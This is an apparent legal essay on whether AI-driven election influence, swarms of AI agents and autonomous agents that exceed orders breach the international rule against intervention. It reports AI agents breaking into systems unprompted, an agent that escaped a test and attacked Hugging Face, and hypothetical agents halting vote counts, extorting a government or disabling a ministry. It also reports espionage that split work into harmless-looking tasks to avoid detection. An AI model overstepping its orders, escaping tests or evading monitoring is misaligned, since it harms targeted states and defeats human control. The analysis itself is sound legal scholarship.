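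Nobody has shown that the campaign changed the result. Donald Trump's victory depended on fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so even a small effect could have mattered, but millions of people also saw ordinary campaigning and news. Hackers got into the systems of some local election boards, but Schmitt reports that they did not use this access to affect the vote.

The Obama administration never accused Russia of breaking a specific rule of international law. When it imposed sanctions, it referred only to "established international norms of behavior". The indictments alleged a conspiracy to obstruct the lawful functions of the US government by dishonest means, but that is an offence under American law.

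Tsagourias finds that Russia's 2016 campaign did not breach the non-intervention rule as traditionally understood, because it did not interfere with how the election was run. Schmitt thinks the two best arguments for a breach rest on the false American identities and the leaked emails, but admits that both are open to challenge. The argument about identities is stronger, because the leak gave voters genuine information. But the United States did not make such an argument, though it had every reason to, so the 2016 campaign is weak evidence that the rule covers covert persuasion.

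### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 per cent. He had declared no campaign spending but had become extremely popular on TikTok. Ten days later, Romania's president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts, most of which had become very active shortly before the vote, and payments totalling $381,000 from one TikTok user to others who promoted Georgescu. The reports also recorded more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems and said the methods suggested that the attackers had a state's resources.

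On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, two days before the planned run-off. It cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in breach of electoral law. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025.

The published reports pointed towards Russia but did not prove that it had run the TikTok campaign, and Russia denied interfering. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had traced part of the online promotion to a campaign paid for by the mainstream National Liberal Party. The party denied trying to help Georgescu. Nobody showed that the cyberattacks had altered the count or established how many votes the TikTok campaign had won. The court mentioned AI, but it is unclear how much the campaign used it. The Venice Commission, which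 advises European states on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

Romanian officials spoke of hybrid attacks but do not appear to have publicly accused Russia of breaching the non-intervention rule. That accusation would have been difficult under Romania's own 2021 position, which requires a coercive act, a goal of changing the target state's behaviour, and a causal link between the act and the effect on the state's affairs.

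Romania lost the election it had planned, but its own court annulled the vote, which makes it harder to show that a foreign state took control away from Romania. Romania could reply that foreign deception had left the court with no acceptable alternative. This reply would be convincing if the evidence showed that a foreign state had made a fair vote impossible. It would be weaker if the main problem was that a candidate had broken campaign finance rules, because Romania would then have been enforcing its own law.

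### How persuasive is AI?

Neither election offers a good way to measure persuasion, because nobody knows how people would have voted without it. Experiments can compare people who talked to an AI system with similar people who did not.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They moved it 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

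In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

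Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers also paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing policy with a stranger.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views while they used it for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, let them use a custom-built assistant for four weeks, and then divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two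 groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on this measure could be zero. A broader attitude scale showed a small effect that was just statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

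The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade its users. After five weeks, only a third of them had heard anything from it about basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered the subject. Those who encountered it more often were no more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it.

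Lawyers are most suspicious of covert influence, but in these results the open conversation was far more effective. If the AI persuades mainly by giving people more arguments, it is doing what the law has always allowed. The false claims are a better reason for concern, because the people who hear them cannot easily filter them out.

### False personas

A false persona combines concealment with open argument. An AI system can pretend to be a retired teacher in the target state and argue at length for a candidate, hiding only who is really speaking. Velez and colleagues did not test false personas, so the small covert effect they found does not show that such personas are harmless.

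States and companies have already built systems of this kind. In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced action against 968 X accounts that belonged to what it called an AI-enhanced Russian bot farm. The department said that an employee of the state broadcaster RT had led the software's development and that Russia's security service was involved. Many of the fake users claimed to be American. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its Claude model to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. The model determined when each persona would comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral, and Anthropic could not confirm that a government was the customer.

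The best-known test of such personas took place on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. Their draft reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of ordinary users. After an outcry over the lack of consent, they did not publish the study. The result suggests that such personas can persuade people, but the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, and most voters don't.

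The models in these examples were much weaker than current ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public. A current model could probably run more personas for longer and with fewer mistakes, but it would still have to find people who wanted to talk to it.

Invented citizens deceive people about who is speaking and how many others agree. Schmitt's argument about the Russian accounts applies to both deceptions, but a voter who wrongly believes that everyone in town supports a candidate can still vote for the rival. The case would be different if the personas stopped the state from doing something. Suppose a government holds an online consultation on a new law, and a foreign state's agents submit so many invented replies, five million of them, that officials can no longer find the real ones. The government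 could no longer consult its own citizens, and coercion-as-control could cover that even if every invented reply was polite and well argued.

### What a one-point shift could do

Suppose ten million people vote in an election between two candidates. If a campaign persuades 1 per cent of them, or 100,000 people, to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 200,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

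This calculation assumes that the campaign reaches everyone. In the experiment, the one-point estimate was an average across people who used the covert chatbot, including those who never encountered the subject. To apply it to an election, one has to multiply it by the share of voters who use such a chatbot:

change in margin = 2 × number of voters × share reached × share of those reached who switch

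| Share of the ten million voters reached | Change in margin at 1 point | Change in margin at 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200,000 | 4,200,000 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 420,000 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 42,000 |

The last column is an upper limit, because no foreign state could get every voter, or even one in ten, to sit through a persuasive conversation. The estimates also come from a single issue on which few Americans had firm views. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people care more and hear from both sides, but they note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

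More than nine million people voted in Romania's first round, and fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second candidate, who advanced to the run-off, from the third. If about 1,500 people had switched from the second candidate to the third, the order would have been reversed. A covert chatbot that switched one in every hundred users this way would have needed only about 150,000 users.

### Why a decisive effect does not prove coercion

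Proving that a foreign campaign decided an election would not prove that the campaign was coercive. Suppose a foreign government publishes honest advertisements under its own name, and they persuade 30,000 people to switch from one candidate to her opponent, who wins by 50,000 votes. The advertisements changed the result without taking away anyone's choice, as a good speech by Obama might.

An operation can count as intervention even if it fails, so Schmitt treats President Trump's repeated claim that Russian interference did not affect the 2016 election result as legally irrelevant.

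Effects still matter to governments such as New Zealand and Germany, which require them to reach a certain level of seriousness. But this threshold only excludes trivial cases of coercion. It doesn't make persuasion coercive when the effects are serious. Denmark's test of decisive impact doesn't either, because Denmark also says that persuasion is not enough.

A legal adviser who wants to show coercion should look for people who could not vote, or officials who could not run the election, before estimating how many minds the campaign changed. The targeted state has a stronger claim if a false notice about polling day keeps 20,000 people at home than if fake personas posing as citizens persuade 100,000 people to change their votes.

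## Do many small acts add up to one intervention?

The usual test for coercion suits a single, visible event, such as a falsified vote count or a locked payment system, where a lawyer can judge how much control the target state lost. Autonomous agents make it practical for a state to commit thousands of minor acts against another state at once, none serious enough to prompt a diplomatic protest. If lawyers judge each act separately, these acts may never breach the non-intervention rule, however much harm they do in total.

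### What agents already do at scale

The best evidence of scale comes from espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a campaign the company linked to the Chinese state. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, and decided what to take. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The operators had divided the work into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so nobody could have recognised the campaign from one task.

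Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes newer cases. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It used AI at every stage, and the operator stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows. A separate group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Some of its AI agents kept working while their operators were away, but people took part in the break-ins. Anthropic did not say that a state was behind this group, and it gave no percentage for how much of the work AI did in either case.

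These campaigns show that a few people can now run a very large operation, but spying is not coercive, because a ministry can still govern after a foreign agent copies its email. Global Affairs Canada's *International Law applicable in cyberspace* treats cyber espionage as lawful under international law and not as a breach of territorial sovereignty. Copying the email of fifty ministries isn't coercive either. Adding acts together can show that coercion was serious, but only if at least some of the acts took away a little of the state's ability to run its affairs or put some pressure on its decisions.

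### The composite act

Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers composite acts, which are breaches consisting of a series of actions or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". Genocide is the standard example, because a state usually commits it through many killings and other acts with the intent to destroy a group.

Under the article, the breach occurs when an act, together with the earlier ones, is enough to make the series wrongful. The breach then counts as having begun with the first act in the series, and it lasts for as long as the acts continue. Until enough acts have accumulated, the legal status of the first one is uncertain. The series can be wrongful whether or not the individual acts are unlawful for other reasons.

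Lawyers disagree about whether Article 15 applies to the non-intervention rule. The International Law Commission's commentary limits the article to obligations that concern "some aggregate of conduct", such as the bans on genocide and apartheid. A single act can breach the non-intervention rule, so on this reading the article probably doesn't cover it.

Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* argues for a wider reading. The text of Article 15 contains no such limit, and the commentary gives its examples only as illustrations. Tribunals have also found composite breaches of ordinary obligations. In creeping expropriation, for instance, a state takes away the value of a foreign investor's factory through a series of smaller measures, without ever formally seizing it.

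The comparison with expropriation is the most helpful part of this argument. An investor can lose a factory through one decree or through fifty, and the loss is the same. Coercion-as-control also depends on the result, namely whether the state can still carry out its choice. It would be strange if a foreign state could lawfully take away that ability just by doing it in small steps.

A lawyer who prefers the narrow reading may not need Article 15 to treat many small acts as one intervention. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court assessed American support for the contras as a whole, without asking whether each payment or delivery was coercive. If officers give one instruction to 10,000 agents, it is natural to call the result one operation, just as an artillery bombardment is one attack. In 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test took roughly 17,600 actions while breaking into the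 AI company Hugging Face, according to Just Security. Few people would describe that as 17,600 separate intrusions. Article 15 becomes more important when officers give many separate orders, perhaps months apart.

Some governments have accepted, at least in part, that small acts can add up. The German government says that cyber activities targeting foreign elections may be intervention "either individually or as part of a wider campaign", which can include tactics outside cyberspace. Canada accepts that a series of cyber activities can violate territorial sovereignty even if no single one would, but it does not say the same about intervention.

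### Accumulation of incidents

Lawyers have more experience of adding acts together in the law of self-defence. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, which must be graver than a minor use of force. A state that suffers a long series of small raids may therefore argue, under the accumulation of events doctrine, that together they amount to an armed attack.

The International Court of Justice has left room for the doctrine but has never found that small attacks added up to an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, it considered whether cross-border incursions amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". In a later case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, it considered an attack on a ship both by itself and together with the others the United States had listed. Several governments, including Austria, Belgium, France and Singapore, have since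 applied the doctrine to cyber operations. NATO adopted similar language in 2021. Its press office told Defense One (2021) that several low-impact incidents by the same actor can have the same impact as one destructive attack.

The doctrine remains controversial. The Lieber Institute's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* notes that states have used it to justify retaliation and disproportionate responses. Just Security replies that this danger is much smaller for intervention, because a finding of intervention does not by itself entitle anyone to use force. That is fair, but a government could still group unrelated incidents together to excuse countermeasures.

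### A common author and a common plan

Article 15 refers to a breach "by a State", so all the acts in the series must be attributable to the same state. It doesn't expressly require a common plan, but the acts must form a series, and a cluster of similar incidents is not enough. The European Court of Human Rights used a comparable idea in a case about British treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland, looking for breaches numerous and interconnected enough to form a pattern. The rule that the state is accused of breaking may also make a plan necessary. Genocide requires a specific intent, and in Germany's view, intervention requires an intention to intervene.

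The accumulation doctrine emphasizes the connection between incidents more. Belgium looks for "links in time, source, and cause". According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)*, France refers to coordinated attacks from the same entity or from different entities acting in concert. France's sentence is badly constructed, however, and the condition about who carries out the attacks may apply only to cyberattacks that accompany a physical attack.

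A common plan is probably the best evidence that many small acts form one intervention, even if the law doesn't strictly require a plan. Without one, ten thousand angry letters to a ministry may only show that a policy is unpopular.

### Ten thousand false objections

Suppose a state wants to stop its neighbour from building houses. Officials in the neighbour's national planning office must consider every objection before they decide an application. The state's officers instruct 10,000 agents to file objections in the names of invented residents. Each objection is false but plausible, and takes an official ten minutes to deal with.

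If each agent files one objection, the officials lose 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours. The office has 500 officials who each work seven hours a day, which gives it 3,500 hours every working day. Its genuine work takes 3,000 of those hours, so it can use the other 500 to clear all the false objections by the fourth day. The neighbour has wasted some public money but still controls its own affairs.

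The result is very different if each agent files one objection every working day. The work that the office cannot finish then grows as follows:

daily growth in backlog = genuine work + (false objections ÷ 6) − hours available

With 10,000 objections a day, the backlog grows by 3,000 + 1,667 − 3,500, or about 1,167 hours a day. Suppose also that officials take cases in order and that an application lapses if the office doesn't decide it within 30 working days. Once the backlog reaches 105,000 hours, which is 30 days' work for the whole office, officials can no longer reach new applications in time.

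| False objections per working day | Official hours used per day | Daily growth in backlog (hours) | Working days until new applications cannot be decided in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 0 | Never |
| 3,000 | 500 | 0 | Never |
| 3,500 | 583 | 83 | 1,260 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 1,167 | 90 |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 23 |

Hours lost are therefore a poor measure of control. At 3,000 objections a day, the office loses a seventh of its working time but still decides every case. At 10,000, it copes for 90 working days, and applications that arrive after that start to lapse on about day 120. From then on, houses go unbuilt even if officials would have approved them, so the neighbour is no longer carrying out its own housing policy.

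That is the most convincing date for the breach. On day 60, officials are still making every decision, although new applications already wait 20 working days and the neighbour might call this a serious interference. The International Court of Justice was similarly strict in a dispute over the diversion of the Danube, holding that Czechoslovakia's breach occurred only when it diverted the river, not during the year it spent preparing. Once the applications start to lapse, however, Article 15 would date the breach back to the first false objection.

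The neighbour would act before day 120. If it could check residents' identities quickly, or if software could sort the objections in ten seconds each, the daily loss would fall from 1,667 hours to about 28. An office that can fix the problem this easily has not lost control, just as a finance ministry has not lost control if its staff can make payments by hand. But plausible objections are difficult to sort, and software that rejects false ones will reject some genuine ones too. If the only remedy is to stop accepting objections, the neighbour keeps its planning system but has to give up the public's right to be heard, which it had also chosen to grant.

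In a tax system, the damage could come sooner. Suppose the law suspends a tax payment until an official rules on the taxpayer's objection, and the agents file objections in the names of real taxpayers. If each objection delays €5,000, 10,000 of them delay €50 million. The treasury might run short of money long before officials had more objections than they could handle. Canada lists tax collection among the inherently governmental functions, so there would be little doubt that the operation concerned the state's internal affairs.

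### One campaign against thirty states

Now suppose the officers divide the 10,000 daily objections equally among thirty states, each with a planning office like the neighbour's. Each office receives about 333 a day, which take up 56 hours, or the time of eight officials. All thirty offices can absorb this, so no state loses control of anything, even though together they still lose 1,667 hours a day.

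Each state has its own right under the non-intervention rule, so the thirty losses cannot simply be combined into one claim. In *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Paul Ducheine of the NATO Defense College considers a way around the same problem in the law of self-defence. Ducheine imagines a day in 2031 when a corrupted phone update disables payments across Europe, ransomware stops the trains and sabotage cuts the power in Sweden and Denmark. NATO's council then counts the effects, victims and attackers together and declares that an armed attack has occurred.

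This would be a new interpretation even for NATO, and it builds on a treaty in which members agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. States have no such general agreement about intervention. The thirty governments would still gain by comparing their records, because a pattern across their countries could show that the objections had one source and a hostile purpose. That would help any state that had suffered enough to bring its own claim.

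Small acts divided equally among thirty states might well add up to an intervention. The same share would affect some states more than others, and in a very small state whose planning office has only eight officials, it would take up all their time. The thirty states might also share a system, such as a common customs database, and then all the objections would arrive in the same queue.

### Several sponsors

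Four states might each send 2,500 objections a day to the same office without knowing about the others. The office can handle 3,000 a day, so it could cope with any one state, but together they send 10,000 and the applications begin to lapse.

If the four states had agreed to do this, they could hardly escape responsibility by dividing up the work. The Court's definition of intervention in the Nicaragua judgment expressly covers "groups of States". Ducheine suggests that a common goal or a coordinated campaign could connect different attackers, and Singapore's reference to hackers "acting in concert" supports this. But if four states overload an office by chance, they are not acting in concert, so each is responsible for its own conduct, and none has done enough by itself. The neighbour can then lose control of its planning system without any state having intervened. This result is unattractive,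 but it seems to follow from current law.

The answer should be different for a state that knows what the others are doing. If its officers see that the office is already at its limit and send another 2,500 objections to overwhelm it, they are choosing to take control away. Lawyers judge an act in its actual circumstances, which here include a queue that other states created.

The neighbour may not be able to tell these situations apart. Investigators often connect incidents by their similar methods, but Anthropic found that the method it documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Four unrelated sponsors could therefore look like one. Just Security warns of the opposite mistake, because agents in a single campaign may each develop different methods and so look unrelated.

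### Damage that takes years

A patient attacker could send 3,500 objections a day, slightly more than the office can handle. The table shows that new applications would then be safe for 1,260 working days, or about five years. Article 15 sets no time limit, and according to the commentary, an interruption does not necessarily prevent the earlier acts from counting. Estonia's defence ministry took a similar view of armed attack, telling Defense One that long-term operations might cause as much damage as a single cyberattack.

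But over time it becomes harder to say what caused the loss. The neighbour could have kept up by hiring twelve more officials, so the attacker will argue that a tight budget stopped the housebuilding. This argument is reasonable if the neighbour knew the objections were false and did nothing for years. It is much weaker if the neighbour believed they were genuine, because the attacker would then be relying on its own deception.

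The slow campaign also weakens Belgium's "links in time". Dating the breach back to the first objection helps the neighbour only if it can still show where that objection came from. An office that routinely deletes files after three years might be able to prove only the later part of the campaign.

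## Is it intervention if the AI agent did what nobody ordered?

Officers who flood a planning office with false objections intend the result, but officers who use an AI agent may get a result they never wanted. In the third version of the referendum story, an agent ordered only to read an electoral commission's email locked out the administrators and halted the count. The neighbour lost control of its vote, which is what coercion-as-control means, but nobody acting for the other state had chosen to take that control away.

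Several AI companies reported in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems without being told to. If the law treats an AI agent's conduct as the state's own, whether the state has breached the non-intervention rule depends on whether the rule requires intent.

### No general rule on fault

Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires attribution and a breach, but does not mention fault. The International Law Commission left the question of fault to each rule and declined to set a presumption either way. Its commentary, which Schmitt quotes, gives the prohibition of genocide as an example of a rule that requires intent. Under other rules, it may not matter whether officials meant to cause the result or even noticed it. A rule can also require intent implicitly, and the dispute is over whether the prohibition of intervention does.

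States have no minds, so when a rule requires intent, lawyers look for it in the people who acted for the state. An AI agent's plan does not substitute for those people's intent. The agent's log might contain the step "lock out the administrators to keep access", which would be good evidence of why the count stopped, but no international court has treated a program's output as a state's intention.

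### Schmitt's argument for requiring intent

Schmitt argues that the law still applies to an operation even when nobody directed each step, because people programmed the system and decided to use it. If officers launch an agent to stop an election and it does so, they intended the result, even if they cannot explain how the agent achieved it.

The difficulty arises when an operation's result differs from what the state intended. Schmitt imagines an operation meant only to map a foreign computer system but which unexpectedly damages it. The sovereignty rule does not require intent, so the state has breached it if the damage is serious enough. In Schmitt's view, the less control a state has over an operation, the more reason it has to bear the consequences of mistakes itself rather than leave them to the victim.

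Schmitt argues that intervention is different because the state must be trying to deprive another state of a choice within its reserved domain. If an agent unexpectedly takes away that choice, the state behind it was not trying to do so and has not intervened, however serious the harm.

In Schmitt's example, a state secretly uses autonomous tools to steal another state's vaccine research during a pandemic. It wants a copy and does not want to slow the work. But when the laboratories discover the theft, they close temporarily to check that their data are still reliable, which delays the vaccine. The pandemic response is within the victim's reserved domain, and the theft forced the laboratories to stop. On Schmitt's reasoning, this is still not intervention, because the state that stole the research did not seek the delay.

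The tools in this example work as their users intended, and the victim's sensible reaction causes the delay. Many intrusions lead to interruptions like this, so without an intent requirement, a good deal of espionage could count as intervention.

Schmitt's argument for requiring intent works well for coercion-as-extortion, because a demand connects the threatened harm to the choice the attacker wants to influence. It is less convincing for coercion-as-control, where the act itself takes away the choice and the count stops whether or not anyone wanted it to. The argument does not explain why intent should be necessary when there is no demand.

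An autonomous agent could extort another government without its operators intending it. Suppose officers tell an agent to get better terms in a fishing negotiation, and it locks the other side's files and offers to release them in return for a larger quota. The other government has received a real demand and threat, but the officers may not learn of either until the next day. If they then keep quiet and accept the quota, they are knowingly using the threat, but if they immediately disown the message and unlock the files, it is hard to say that their state tried to coerce anyone.

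### An election that nobody meant to disrupt

Suppose a state plants malware in its neighbour's military command network. The malware also infects the electoral commission's servers and severely disrupts a national election. The state's officers launched the operation deliberately but did not mean to affect the vote.

Lawyers who reject an intent requirement would call this intervention, because the neighbour has lost control of its election just as completely as if the officers had planned it. A state owes reparation only for wrongful acts, so if this is not a breach, the neighbour may have to pay for the new election itself. An intent requirement also gives every attacker an excuse, and the evidence that could disprove it is usually in the attacker's own files.

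On the other hand, a rule that didn't require intent would cover much ordinary harm, such as smoke drifting across a border. Intervention also carries more stigma than a violation of sovereignty, so it would be strange if it were easier to prove. Accusing a state of intervention means saying that it tried to take over another state's decision, which doesn't fairly describe an accident.

The argument about reparation is weaker if the sovereignty rule applies to cyber operations, because the neighbour could then claim under that rule without proving intent. But Britain does not accept that the rule applies, so on its view requiring intent for intervention could leave the neighbour with no claim. Britain therefore has a better reason than most governments not to require intent, and its definition of coercion, which refers to the loss of a state's "freedom of control", would allow this.

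In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court found that the United States had intervened by supporting the contras in order to coerce Nicaragua. The contras wanted to overthrow the Sandinista government, but the Court did not think Nicaragua had to prove that the United States shared this aim. By analogy, officers who use an agent to coerce another state could be responsible for intervention even if the agent goes further than they wanted. The analogy does not help when the officers did not want to coerce anyone, as in the malware case.

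### What governments say about intent

Most of the experts behind *Tallinn Manual 2.0* thought that coercion had to be intentional. The table shows what some governments say.

| Position | What it says about intent | Could an accident be intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | The state interferes "with a view to" coercion, and its goal must be to change the target's behaviour | No |
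| Finland (2020) | The state acts with the purpose of compelling or coercing the target | No |
| New Zealand (2020, kept in 2025) | The state must intend to deprive the target of control, but the effects may be evidence of this | No, but the state may have trouble proving that it was an accident |
| Germany (2021) | The state must intend to intervene, because the rule would otherwise be too broad | No |
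| Switzerland (2021) | The state "seeks to cause" another to act differently | Probably not |
| Canada (2022) | Coercion includes activities "designed to deprive" a state of its freedom of choice | Probably not |
| Australia (2020) and the United Kingdom (2022) | Their definitions of coercion refer to the loss of control and do not mention intent | Unclear |
| Thailand (2025) | An intention to compel is unnecessary | Possibly, if the effects are severe |

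Most governments that mention intent require it, so an adviser should start by assuming that it is required. But they do not all require the same intent. If a state secretly wipes its neighbour's voter register out of revenge, it intends to take away the neighbour's control, which meets New Zealand's test. It is less clear that the state meets the Dutch test, which requires an aim of changing the neighbour's behaviour, because it may not care what the neighbour does next.

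These statements all leave open whether a result counts as intended if officers expect it but do not want it. Many governments with published positions say nothing about intent, and they may have good reason to wait before addressing it. A government with cyber forces would welcome an intent requirement when its own agent causes an accident, but not when another state's agent does.

### Five possible standards

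A rule could deal with unwanted results in several ways. Suppose a data centre holds both a video game company's servers and a tax authority's records. Officers of a foreign state send an AI agent to shut it down, and tax collection stops for a month.

- **Purpose:** The officers wanted to stop tax collection.
- **Near-certain knowledge:** They only wanted to ruin the game company, but knew that tax collection would almost certainly stop too. Criminal lawyers call this oblique intent.
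- **Accepted risk:** They knew there was a real chance that tax collection would stop, and went ahead anyway. Criminal lawyers call this recklessness.
- **Inference from effects:** The officers must have intended the result, but a lawyer may conclude that they did from what happened, unless there is a better explanation.
- **Pure effects:** The operation stopped tax collection, and it does not matter what the officers wanted or knew.

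Inference from effects is a way of proving intent, so a lawyer can use it with either a purpose or a knowledge standard. The Dutch and Finnish positions are closest to a purpose standard. New Zealand's position also allows intent to be inferred from effects, and Thailand's is closest to a standard based on effects alone. No position in the table expressly adopts an accepted-risk standard.

### The treaty campaign and the land register

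Two cases show how much the choice of standard matters.

In the first, a parliament is about to vote on a defence treaty. A foreign state's officers tell an agent to "weaken support for the treaty" and give it no other instructions. They expect it to write articles and social media posts. Instead, it disables the foreign ministry's computers for two weeks. The ministry cannot give parliament the documents it needs by the legal deadline, and the treaty lapses.

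In the second, an agent protects a state's tax authority and has permission to disable any server that attacks it. Criminals attack the authority through a hijacked server in another country, and the agent shuts the server down within seconds. The server also runs that country's land register, so nobody there can legally buy or sell a house for ten days.

| Standard | Treaty campaign | Land register |
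|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Probably not, because the officers only wanted to persuade people | No |
| Near-certain knowledge | Only if they knew the agent would almost certainly disable the ministry | Only if they knew it would almost certainly disable the register |
| Accepted risk | Yes, if they knew the agent might do this and set no limits | Possibly, if they knew it might shut down a public service |
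| Inference from effects | Probably, unless the state can show what it ordered | Probably not, because the criminals' attack explains the shutdown |
| Pure effects | Yes | Yes, if losing the register for ten days is serious enough |

The treaty campaign is a harder case under a purpose standard than the table suggests. The officers wanted to change a decision within the reserved domain, which is the goal the Dutch position refers to. A lawyer could argue that this goal plus a coercive act is enough, even if the officers did not choose the act. The better view is that they must also have intended the coercion, since trying to influence another state's vote on a treaty is normally lawful. The wording of their order would matter, though. If they had ordered the agent to stop the treaty by any means necessary, they could hardly claim to have intended only persuasion.

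A purpose standard also rewards ignorance, because officers would be safest if they gave vague orders, skipped the tests and never read the agent's logs. An accepted-risk standard removes much of this advantage. If officers know that agents sometimes break into systems to reach a goal, and still give an agent hacking tools and a vague order, they have accepted the risk that it will use those tools.

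But almost any agent might do something harmful, so an accepted-risk standard would have to specify which risk counts. It should be the risk that the agent will take away another state's control over its own affairs. In the land register case, it would not be enough for the officers to know that the agent might damage a foreign computer.

If other governments infer intent from effects, they would often judge a secretive state wrongly and to its disadvantage. In the treaty campaign, the agent disabled the one ministry that mattered at the critical time, so other governments would naturally assume that the officers had planned it. The officers could correct them by publishing the order, but they would then have to admit to a covert influence campaign. A state that refuses may be blamed for something it did not intend, but that risk results from its own choice to act secretly. The state behind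 the defensive agent is in a better position, because it can publish evidence of the attack on its tax authority.

Schmitt offers another reason why defensive operations are usually not intervention. International law regulates attacks on foreign networks, so stopping such an attack does not interfere with the attacking state's reserved domain. This reasoning would apply if the agent had only disabled another state's hacking operation, but it does not apply here because running a land register is plainly within a state's reserved domain.

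Intent can also develop after an accident. Suppose the officers learn on the first morning that they have disabled the land register. They could restore it safely, but they choose to leave it offline to annoy the other government. From then on, they are intentionally depriving that state of control over the register.

The best reading of current law is that a state must intend to coerce, and that near-certain knowledge should count as intent. It would make little sense to excuse officers who knew what would happen because they would have preferred something else. On this reading and the facts given, neither the treaty campaign nor the original shutdown of the register would be intervention. A standard of accepted risk would deal better with vague orders to autonomous agents, but states would have to adopt it, and there is little sign so far that they have.

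### Unintended uses of force

Lawyers have discussed AI accidents in more detail in relation to the ban on force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, considers cases such as a drone that kills the wrong person because its facial recognition fails, or a surveillance drone that malfunctions over another state and crashes, harming people or property. Most writers think a state breaches the ban only if it intends to use force, but Buchan argues that causing the harm is enough.

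Part of the evidence comes from older accidents. In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the pilots had an outdated map. Writers who require intent point out that China did not specifically allege a breach of the ban on force. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a transgression of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its air defence system misidentified the plane as a fighter jet. Iran argued that the attack would have been just as unlawful if it had been a mistake.

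Neither case is conclusive. Bombing an embassy also violates diplomatic law, so China may have had that law in mind. Iran also accused the United States of gross negligence, which suggests that fault mattered. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of using force in the disputed Bakassi Peninsula, Nigeria said that if it was wrong about owning the territory, it had made an honest and reasonable mistake. The International Court of Justice decided the case without ruling on that argument.

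Recent national positions give Buchan better evidence. Australia and New Zealand consider a cyber operation's "intended or reasonably expected" effects when assessing whether it is a use of force, and the African Union also refers to expected effects. Buchan considers a state responsible if the harm would not have happened without its operation and a reasonable state would have foreseen that harm.

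Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, also favours foreseeability, arguing that a state that uses an AI cyber tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should answer for the predictable harm. The example given is Stuxnet, whose spread beyond its target was a foreseeable risk of using such software. Marques also argues that intention is becoming impractical as a test, because AI systems are so opaque that evidence of it may not exist. This is true of the system's internal workings, but the relevant intention is that of the officers, and their orders, messages and test reports can reveal it much as in any other operation.

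*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that the law on autonomous weapons should extend beyond individual human intent. One of its examples is a drone swarm that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. AI selected the targets, but the drones' maker said the people who launched them knew everything in the area would be dead. Lawyers could call those deaths intentional even under a strict test, so the example is of little use for understanding accidents.

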